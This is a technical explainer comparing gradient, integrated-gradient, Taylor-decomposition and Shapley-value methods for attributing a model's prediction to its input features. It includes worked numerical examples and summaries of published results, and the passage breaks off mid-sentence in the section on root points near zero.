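# Taylor-expansion and Shapley-value explanations of model predictions, compared with gradient methods

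## What an attribution score is and what it is measured against

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by dividing that output among the numbers in the model's input. The trained model takes d numbers, called features, and returns a single number. An attribution method then gives each feature an attribution score, which is that feature's share of the output. The score is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down.

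*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a small neural network predicts the compressive strength of a concrete mix from features such as its age and how much cement, water and blast furnace slag it contains. For one mix, the network predicted low strength. According to the scores, the small amount of cement and below-average age lowered the prediction, while the large amount of slag partly offset them.

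Explanations like this are post-hoc, a term that Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use for methods that take a trained model as given rather than build interpretability into its structure. The scores describe the model, which may be wrong about the world. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading them as causal effects. A score for slag measures how slag affected the prediction, but adding slag to a real mix might have a different effect.

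Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes, either at the input itself or, as in integrated gradients, along a path that leads to it. Taylor methods approximate the model with a polynomial around a chosen point and take the scores from the polynomial's terms. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, switch features on and off in every combination and score each feature by the average change in output when it is switched on.

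### The output and its gradient

The model is a function f that takes x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a real number f(x), and φᵢ is the score of feature i. A classifier returns one number per class, so whoever asks for an explanation must choose which number to explain. The usual choice is the logit, the raw score of a class before softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. The choice can change the explanation. Samek and colleagues explained the class "passenger car" for an image that also contained a locomotive. Both vehicles contributed in the explanation of the raw score, but the locomotive counted against "passenger car" when they explained the log-ratio of that class's probability to the probability of all the others.

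Computing f(x) takes one forward pass through the layers, from input to output. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of the d partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each the rate at which the output changes when feature i alone changes by a tiny amount. A backward pass computes all d of them together by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. Working forwards would take d passes, according to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), but the backward pass needs more memory because the computer must store intermediate results. Blondel and Roulet (2024) state in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* that computing a gradient takes no more than a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate f. Methods that alter features one by one and rerun the model need at least on the order of d evaluations, according to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable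 AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). An image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 50,176 even before colours are counted separately.

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive output, a network of weighted sums and ReLUs computes the same weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which such a network has a constant gradient. The one-unit network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has two linear regions, which meet at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Its gradient is (0, 0) where x₁ + x₂ < 1 and (1, 1) where x₁ + x₂ > 1.

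Linear regions can usually be treated as patterns of on and off units. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes an exception when a whole layer is off, since several neighbouring patterns can then share one linear function. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) therefore distinguishes definitions based on activation patterns from those based on linear functions. The property that matters for attribution is the constant gradient within each region.

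### The comparison point

When we blame a concrete mix's low predicted strength on a shortage of cement, we are comparing the mix with one that had more cement. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that whenever people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. They represent the absence of the features with a baseline x′, a complete input. They suggest a black image for image models and an embedding vector of zeros for text models. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average of the data, random draws from the training set, and a blurred copy of the image.

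If features without influence must score zero, an attribution method cannot divide up f(x) without a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives a short proof. Take a model that returns 7 for every input. No feature has any influence, so all the scores are zero and cannot add up to 7. With a baseline, the scores only need to add up to 7 − 7 = 0.

The choice of baseline affects the scores even when the model and input stay the same. Sarpong and Commey use f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and both integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each feature ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. Both results are valid because they explain the same prediction relative to different baselines.

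Taylor methods usually start from a root point x̃, where f(x̃) = 0. One picks a baseline for what it represents, such as an empty picture, and a root point for the output it produces. Because the output at a root is zero, the scores can account for f(x) itself and not just for the difference between two outputs. In a two-class model with a single logit, a root is an input for which the model gives both classes equal probability.

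Measuring from a baseline can give different scores than measuring from a root. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2 and let the input be (3, 1), with output 2. The baseline (0, 0) has output −2, so the scores are 3 and 1, which sum to the rise of 4. The point (1, 1) is a root, and the scores from there are 2 and 0, which sum to the output of 2. Every other point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 is also a root, and each gives different scores. A baseline is also a root when its output is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's output is at least close to zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output.

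### Five properties

When an explanation looks odd, either the method or the model may be at fault, and Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to tell which from empirical tests. They and many others therefore evaluate methods by their properties, meaning rules that count as satisfied only if the method follows them for every model. Five of these properties come up often.

- *Completeness* holds when the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). If the output is 7 at the input and 2 at the baseline, the scores total 5. Game theorists call this efficiency.
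- *Dummy* holds when a feature that never affects the output scores zero. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁², the score of x₂ is always 0.
- *Symmetry* holds when two features get equal scores if swapping them leaves f unchanged and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For x₁x₂ at (3, 3), measured from (0, 0), the two scores must match.
- *Linearity* holds when the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the scores for each model. A feature that scores 4 in one model and 2 in another scores 3 in their average.
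- *Implementation invariance* holds when two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores. One network might return x₁ directly and another ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), which is the same number.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size of a score, and that without it we would know only that a score of 3 is larger than a score of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for implementation invariance because training can settle on either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on little more than the random starting point, and they think it undesirable for the explanation to depend on which set is chosen.

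The word "never" is essential in the definition of dummy. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that a local version, which gives a feature a score of zero if it has no effect near the input, conflicts with completeness. Suppose a model returns 1 when x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, the input has x₁ = 5, and the baseline has x₁ = −5. No feature has any effect near the input, so the local version would make every score zero, but completeness requires the scores to sum to 1, the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline.

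### Taylor's theorem

Taylor's theorem approximates a smooth function near a point a by a polynomial whose coefficients are derivatives at a. Written out to second order for d variables, it reads

f(x) = f(a) + Σᵢ ∂ᵢf(a)·(xᵢ − aᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ(a)·(xᵢ − aᵢ)(xⱼ − aⱼ) + R(x).

The first sum is the first-order term. It has one summand per feature, so it is an obvious source of scores. The double sum is the second-order term, and H is the Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives. A diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ measures the curvature of f along feature i. An off-diagonal entry Hᵢⱼ measures an interaction, which is how the effect of feature i changes as feature j changes, so its summand belongs to the pair rather than to either feature alone. For the image of 50,176 pixels, the Hessian has about 2.5 billion entries, though nearly half are duplicates because Hᵢⱼ = Hⱼᵢ.

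R(x) is the remainder, the difference between the output and the polynomial. It shrinks faster than the squared distance as x approaches a, but this doesn't limit its size at any given distance. If the expansion stops after the first-order term, the remainder equals the double sum above with the second derivatives taken at some point on the segment between a and x. So the first-order scores miss little if f curves little between the two points.

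The function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ outputs 5 at the input (1, 3). Its gradient at (0, 0) is (2, 0), so the first-order terms of the Taylor expansion around that point are 2 and 0. The only non-zero second derivatives are H₁₂ = H₂₁ = 1, so the second-order terms add up to ½·(3 + 3) = 3. The remainder is zero, and the terms sum to the output, 2 + 3 = 5.

A ReLU network is smooth only inside its linear regions. If the segment between a and x stays inside one region, the second derivatives along it are zero and the first-order expansion is exact. If a and x lie in different regions, the gradient jumps somewhere between them, and the first-order expansion can be badly wrong even though the Hessian at a is zero.

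### Linear models, and where the methods part

For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, the methods have nothing to disagree about. The output differs from the output at the baseline by the sum of the terms wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the score of feature i is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ),

its weight times its change from the baseline. The gradient is w everywhere, so it makes no difference where, or along which path, one measures it. The Taylor expansion is exact after the first-order term. And moving feature i from its baseline value to its actual value changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) whatever the other features are doing, so the average over all combinations is that same number. Samek and colleagues spell out these steps for models without the constant b and a comparison point of zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods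 for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a converse for the five methods they studied: only if the model behaves linearly do the scores of every subset of features add up to the effect of removing that subset.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive the formula from the properties alone, so it holds for any method that satisfies them. The linear model is the sum of the constant b and d pieces wᵢxᵢ. Each piece wᵢxᵢ depends only on feature i, so by dummy the other features score zero, and by completeness feature i gets the whole change wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Linearity then lets us add the scores from each piece. The same reasoning shows why symmetry needs its condition about equal values. For x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), measured from (0, 0), the scores must be 5 and 1, whereas a rule that demanded equal scores whenever the function is symmetric would require 3 and 3.

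Some gradient methods depart slightly from this agreement. For a linear model, the plain gradient is the weight wᵢ alone, not multiplied by the change in the input. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) shows that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, also returns the weight. Leaving out the change can reverse a ranking. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model of future capital, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, for someone who put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so it is larger for the second investment, which is the right place to put the next dollar. Measured from zero, however, the first investment contributes far more to the final $115,000, with $105,000 against $10,000 from the second.

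Taimeskhanov and Garreau show how closely the agreement carries over to nearly linear models, with a bound that applies to any smooth model whose features lie between 0 and 1. Any method with completeness, dummy and linearity returns the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a correction of length at most ½·L·d·M. Here d is the number of features, and M is the largest curvature of f anywhere in that range, measured by the norm of its Hessian. L, which the proof assumes to be finite, limits how much the scores can change when the model changes slightly. The bound is zero for linear models but grows with d, so for an image model it is probably too loose to be of much use unless the curvature is tiny.

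When a model is nonlinear, attribution scores can disagree even if there is only one feature. Let f(x) = ReLU(x − 1), with input 3 and baseline 0. The output rises by 2 from baseline to input. The gradient at the input times the change in x is 1 × 3 = 3, and the gradient at the baseline times the same change is 0 × 3 = 0.

Interactions between features cause attribution methods to disagree even when the function is linear in each feature separately. For example, 2x₁ + x₁x₂ has an output of 5 at (1, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Multiplying the gradient at the input by the change from the baseline gives scores of 5 and 3, which total 8 because the interaction term, x₁x₂ = 3, is counted in full for both features. The first-order Taylor terms around the baseline are 2 and 0, which leave the interaction out. The Shapley values are 3.5 and 1.5, with half of the interaction assigned to each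 feature.

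## Gradients at the input and along a path

### The gradient at the input

The cheapest attribution method uses the gradient itself. The score of feature i is the partial derivative at the input,

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x),

so the scores measure sensitivity to small changes and cost one forward and one backward pass in total. For images, the result is known as a saliency map. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, trace it to Simonyan and co-workers, who justified it by a first-order Taylor expansion around the input: close to x, the model behaves like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. A pixel has three colour values, so Simonyan's group scored it by the largest of its three absolute derivatives.

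Taking absolute values of the gradient discards the direction of the effect. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that this made clearer pictures for ordinary photographs, possibly because the sign depends on the surroundings. Brightening a ball makes it stand out more if it is white on a dark background, but less if it is dark on a bright one. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the paper found the sign informative.

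A gradient can be zero even when the feature explains the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the output rises by 1, and only x can have caused the rise, but the gradient at 2 is 0. This problem, called saturation, arises because the gradient measures only the effect of small changes at x = 2, where the output is flat, and not the earlier rise between 0 and 1.

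Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x).

Gradient × input estimates how much the output would fall if feature i went to zero and the slope stayed as it is at x. It still takes one forward and one backward pass. The saturating network again gets a score of 2 × 0 = 0. The constants (biases) in that network allow it to level off. In a ReLU network with no biases in any layer, shrinking the whole input towards zero switches no unit on or off, so the gradient stays the same and the scores add up to exactly f(x). Most trained networks have biases, so completeness generally fails for them.

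Smilkov and colleagues noted that multiplying the gradient by the input suits linear models and produces sharper maps, but that some of the sharpness may come from the image rather than from the model. Also, if black is coded as 0, every black pixel scores zero, so the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

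Saliency maps of deep image classifiers tend to look speckled, with high scores on scattered pixels that look meaningless to people. To see why, Smilkov and colleagues moved an image in small steps towards a copy with added noise too faint for people to see. The classifier classified the image correctly at every step, but the derivatives for one pixel's colour values fluctuated widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

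Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, offer a theoretical reason. They studied ReLU networks with random weights, as they are before training. In a plain network, a unit's gradients at two different inputs have a correlation of 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers between the unit and the output, so the correlation is below 0.001 after ten layers. The gradient is a sum over all routes through units that are on. The proof assumes that each input turns on half the units in a layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs. Only half of the units that are on for one input are therefore also on for the other, so the share of routes common to both inputs halves with every layer.

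Residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, keep more of the structure. With batch normalisation, which standardises the values of each unit, the correlation falls only as 1/(β√L), where β scales what each layer adds. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 when β is 0.1 and of 0.1 when β is 1. They expect shattering to decrease during training, so the theorem doesn't establish that the speckles in a trained classifier's map are noise. The experiment with the nearly identical images is more direct evidence, though it follows only one pixel.

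SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

SmoothGrad measures the average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of x by averaging the gradients at n noisy copies of x, which takes n forward and n backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues got the best saliency maps when the noise had a standard deviation σ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. Sarpong and Commey point out that the expected result is exactly the gradient of a different model, whose output at x is the average of f over the noise. This doesn't hold if one averages the absolute values of the gradients.

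Smoothing does little to correct saturation unless the noise is large enough to reach inputs where the function is still rising. For the saturating network at x = 2 with σ = 0.5, the average gradient is the probability that the noise falls below −1, about 0.02. The case for SmoothGrad also rests on a visual comparison on 200 images, in which Smilkov and colleagues judged its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They acknowledge that the speckles could reflect how the network really classifies, in which case a cleaner map would be less accurate.

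### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here α is the fraction of the distance travelled from baseline to input. The score is the part of the output's change that comes through feature i when all the features move from baseline to input together, each at a steady rate. For the saturating network, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output.

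Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the scores.

A ReLU network has kinks where its linear regions meet, but if the line crosses only finitely many of them, the argument works on each piece and the pieces add up. The argument can fail if the line runs along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), where the partial derivatives exist nowhere on the line. Software still returns scores. If it sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, the scores are (0,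 1) when the network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and (1, 0) when it computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Both networks compute the same maximum, so implementation invariance fails in this case.

In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points, which takes m forward and m backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if the two differ. This check takes one more forward pass, at the baseline. Their formula places the last point at the input, so for the saturating network a single step gives 0, the same as gradient times input. Twenty steps give 0.9 and a hundred give 0.98, counting the slope at the kink as 0.

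### Cost sharing and the uniqueness theorems

Economists had the same formula decades earlier, as a rule for sharing the cost of a joint project. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1974 as an extension of the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players. In cost sharing, each tiny bit of demand is a player. Suppose two towns need 1 and 3 units of water, and supplying q units costs q², so the total bill is 16. If the towns' supplies grow from zero in a fixed 1:3 ratio, the marginal cost rises steadily from 0 to 8 and averages 4 per unit, so the towns pay 4 and 12. Charging every unit the final marginal cost of 8, as gradient times input does for this function, would wrongly collect 32, twice the bill.

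The straight line is only one possible route. A path method replaces it with any curve γ(α) from x′ to x:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α) dα.

The proof of completeness carries over to other paths, so the total depends only on the endpoints, although the individual scores depend on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller number, so it gets the full score of 1. If x₁ moves to its final value before x₂ moves, the output rises only while x₂ moves, so x₂ gets the full score. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

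They nevertheless argued that integrated gradients is special because only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and among path methods only the straight line preserves symmetry. Other researchers later found counterexamples to both claims. Symmetry, for instance, constrains only features with matching values, so a method can take the straight line when two features match and a different path otherwise.

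*Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, published in a journal in 2025, repairs the argument with stronger conditions. It starts from a theorem about monotone paths, on which no feature moves away from its final value. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the averages over monotone paths. Non-decreasing positivity forbids negative scores when the output never falls along any monotone path to the input. The Shapley value also satisfies these four conditions, so more is needed to single out integrated gradients, and the paper gives four sets of conditions that do so.

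| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only integrated gradients | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| All baseline methods | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| All baseline methods | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Analytic functions; ReLU networks if non-decreasing positivity is added |
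| All baseline methods | A fixed rule for monomials, continuity of Taylor approximations | Analytic functions |

A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point. The results for ReLU networks apply wherever the integral exists, which excludes cases like the maximum above.

- *Affine scale invariance* means that the scores stay the same when a feature changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
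- *Proportionality* applies when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. The scores must then be proportional to the feature values, like the water bills.
- *Symmetric monotonicity* compares slopes. If the slope of feature i in one model never exceeds the slope of feature j in another, then i may not score more than j per unit of change. A feature that equals its baseline value must score zero.
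- *The rule for monomials* splits a product of powers, measured from the baseline, in proportion to the exponents.
- *Continuity of Taylor approximations* requires the scores of ever longer Taylor polynomials around the baseline to approach the scores of the model.

The last condition makes sense only if the Taylor series converges at the input. This can fail even for a single sigmoid unit, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose series around 0 converges only for |x| < π.

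How much the theorems matter depends on whether one wants these conditions. Invariance to units is hard to object to. Proportionality is natural for dollars in a common fund, but the paper acknowledges that it seems less obvious for model features. It concludes that there is probably no single best attribution method, and that the extra conditions indicate where integrated gradients is the better choice.

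### Averaging over baselines

Integrated gradients shares a limitation with gradient times input. Its factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, even if the model relies on them. A baseline can also be a poor choice even when the model's output for it is near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that the model's score for "elephant" is zero. With this image as the baseline, the attributions could reflect the alteration as well as the input.

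Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training data. They call the method expected gradients:

φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))],

where E is the average over random baselines x′ and over α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The scores measure how feature i moved the output away from its average over the data, and they add up to f(x) minus that average. For the saturating network at x = 2, suppose the baseline is 0 or 1.5 with equal chance. Integrated gradients gives 1 from the first and 0 from the second, so the expected gradient is ½. The average baseline output is also ½, and 1 − ½ = ½.

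Drawing a new baseline and a new α for every sample reduces computation. Running 50 steps from each of 100 baselines would take 5,000 forward and backward passes. The SHAP software library uses 200 samples by default, and each requires one forward and one backward pass. Sampling introduces random error, so the scores add up to the total only approximately.

Erion and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of how the output responds when high-scoring or low-scoring features are kept or removed. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, mostly by a few per cent. Their significance test treats the 18 measures as independent trials, but all of them come from the same kind of data, so it probably overstates the evidence. Expected gradients beat the plain gradient by much more. On one typical measure, expected gradients scored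 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, the plain gradient 0.10 and random scores 0.03. That measure depends on the sign of the scores, and the plain gradient does not reflect whether a feature lies above or below its usual value.

Expected gradients is also called GradientSHAP, and the SHAP documentation presents it as an approximation to Shapley values. The Captum library's version, *GradientShap*, also adds random noise to the input. According to Captum's documentation, the approximation assumes independent features and a linear explanation model. Taking more samples does not remove the need for such assumptions. For min(x₁, x₂) with the single baseline (0, 0), expected gradients converges to the integrated gradients scores (1, 0), not to the Shapley values (½, ½).

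### Other paths

A straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through dim versions of the photograph that may resemble nothing in the training data. Sarpong and Commey note that training does not constrain the gradients there, and these gradients have the same weight in the average as any others. Several variants therefore change the path. At each step, Guided Integrated Gradients changes the features whose gradients are currently smallest. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Manifold Integrated Gradients uses a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic.

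Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, bring in the large structures of an image before the fine detail. They treat the difference between input and baseline as a matrix, one per colour channel, and apply a singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value σₖ that gives its strength, in order from strongest to weakest. Pattern k starts to fade in at

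sₖ = (1 − ω)(1 − σₖ/σ₁)

and is fully present at sₖ + ω. The authors set the overlap ω to 0.4. The strongest pattern then fades in over the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as strong between 30% and 70%, and the faintest ones over the last 40%. With ω = 1 all patterns fade in together, and the method reduces to ordinary integrated gradients.

The method still satisfies completeness, dummy and implementation invariance, because the path depends only on the input and the baseline. Kim and colleagues also prove that if rotating an image by 90 degrees or reflecting it never changes the model's output, the scores rotate or reflect along with the image. But the path need not be monotone, so the uniqueness theorem for monotone paths does not cover the method. For example, suppose the baseline is black and the input is a two-by-two image in which the bottom right pixel is black and the other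 three have the value 1. The strongest pattern alone puts about 0.45 in the bottom right corner, and weaker patterns later cancel it, so that pixel brightens to about 0.4 along the path and then returns to black. It can therefore receive a nonzero score even though it has the same value in the input and the baseline, which cannot happen with ordinary integrated gradients.

To compare paths, Kim and colleagues used the pixel scores as a ranking. They measured the model's confidence as they added pixels from the highest score down, measured it again as they removed pixels in the same order, and subtracted the second result from the first. A larger difference means that the top-ranked pixels matter more to the model. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the results for three classifiers were:

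| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Keeping the intermediate images realistic made almost no difference here, so unrealistic images along the straight line may not be the main weakness of integrated gradients. The two methods that go from coarse to fine did best. But Blur Integrated Gradients also starts from a different baseline, which may explain part of its advantage over the straight line. Across the study's three image collections, the spectral path came first in seven of nine comparisons. With 200 steps, it took 1.21 seconds per image, compared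 with 1.05 for ordinary integrated gradients.

Kim and colleagues note that the decomposition is optimal for reconstructing the image, which doesn't guarantee that the scores are faithful to the model. The benefit also seems specific to images. In a pilot study on text classification, the spectral path came close to ordinary integrated gradients only when the overlap was large, which makes the two paths nearly the same.

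## First-order expansion around a root point

Integrated gradients averages many gradients between a baseline and the input. Simple Taylor decomposition, as Montavon and colleagues call it in their 2017 tutorial, uses a single gradient, taken at a root point, where the model's output is zero. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) trace the idea to the econometricians Bazen and Joutard, who extended the Oaxaca method from linear models to nonlinear ones.

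To explain f(x), one first finds a root point x̃ and computes the gradient there. Each partial derivative is then multiplied by the feature's change from the root to the input:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

A feature scores high only if it differs from its value at the root and the model's output is sensitive to it there. Montavon, Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that detects buildings. For a photograph of a building, a good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred. The difference x − x̃ is then nonzero only in the building's pixels, so the surrounding trees and sky score zero whatever the gradient is. In a colour image, a pixel's score is the sum of the scores of its three colour values.

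The constant term of the Taylor expansion, f(x̃), is not attributed to any feature. It is zero when x̃ is a root, so the scores add up to f(x) − R(x), where R(x) is the remainder. Completeness holds exactly when R(x) is zero.

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) use the points where a two-class model is undecided as reference points. Montavon, Bach and colleagues instead consider detectors whose output is never negative, where zero means the object is absent.

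### One function, several roots

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ − 1 and let the input be (2, 2), with output 3. The gradient at any point is (x₂, x₁), and every point with x₁x₂ = 1 is a root. Four of these roots give the following scores:

| Root | Gradient at the root | Input minus root | Scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 2) | (2, 0.5) | (1.5, 0) | 3 and 0 | 0 |
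| (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | (0, 1.5) | 0 and 3 | 0 |
| (0.25, 4) | (4, 0.25) | (1.75, −2) | 7 and −0.5 | −3.5 |

For this function, the remainder is the product of the two differences in the third column. From (1, 1) both features rise by 1, and the first-order expansion omits the part of the output that comes from their rising together. From (0.5, 2) only x₁ changes, so the remainder is zero and x₁ gets the whole output, while from (2, 0.5) x₂ gets all of it. Both of these sets of scores are complete, but they contradict each other even though the function treats its two features alike. A small remainder is therefore weak evidence for a good explanation. The remainder can also be negative, as in the last row, in which case the scores add up to more than the output.

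The remainder can even be the whole prediction. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) gives the product x₁x₂ near the origin as a case where the method fails, because the two features matter only jointly. The origin is a root of that function, but the gradient there is (0, 0), so both features get a score of zero for every input.

### Choosing a root

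One option is the root nearest to the input, which solves

minimise ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0,

with ξ restricted to valid inputs. The nearest root removes what the model detected while changing the input as little as possible, and a short distance usually keeps the remainder small. It doesn't always give the smallest remainder. In the example, (1, 1) is the nearest root, at a distance of 1.41 from the input, while the two roots with no remainder are at a distance of 1.5.

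Montavon, Bach and colleagues note that if f is smooth and the features can take any value, the gradient at the nearest root is parallel to the line from the root to the input. Otherwise, another point on the surface f = 0 would be closer to the input. For an input with positive output, each score is then a non-negative multiple of (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)², so no feature can count against the prediction, which they regard as an advantage. Samek, Arras and colleagues instead want to allow negative scores, for example for trees in a classifier for urban scenes.

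Montavon, Bach and colleagues tested the nearest root on a small network whose input was an image of two handwritten digits side by side. The network was trained to output 100 if one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. It summed the outputs of a single layer of 400 ReLU units. At an exact root of such a network, every unit outputs zero, and software that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 returns a gradient of zero. The experiment instead used the nearest point at which the output fell below a tenth of its original value. The scores were mostly positive and mostly on the correct digit, but their sum left out a large fraction of the output.

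The network is a sum of ReLUs, so its output can only get steeper along a straight line from a low point up to the input, as more units switch on. The gradient at the low point therefore never overestimates the rise. Even with a single hidden layer, it underestimated the rise considerably.

A second way to find a root is to search along a line. Bach and colleagues take a candidate x′ whose output has the opposite sign from f(x). If f is continuous, it must be zero somewhere on the segment between the two points, and one can find a root by repeatedly halving the segment. Candidates can come from unlabelled data, and one can keep the root with the smallest remainder or average the scores over several good roots.

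The result depends on the candidate. In the example, a search from (2, 2) towards (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while a search towards (0, 2) ends at (0.5, 2). Averaging the scores from (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) gives each feature a score of 1.5, so the explanation is complete and treats the features alike.

Bach and colleagues applied the Taylor method to a digit classifier with 98.25% accuracy. With a blank image as the reference, the bar at the top of a 7 scored high. For images of a 2, they used the most similar 6 as the reference. The upper arc and the tail of the 2 scored high, and in one image so did the empty area where the 6 has its left-hand stroke. A missing stroke can count as evidence only if the reference contains that stroke. For photographs, they expected line searches to work poorly, because even the closest image of another class is far away and the points in between look like neither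 image.

### A root close to zero

For ReLU networks without biases, no search is necessary. Since shrinking the input leaves the gradient of such a network unchanged, f(εx) = εf(x), and εx approaches a root as ε approaches zero. The scores are

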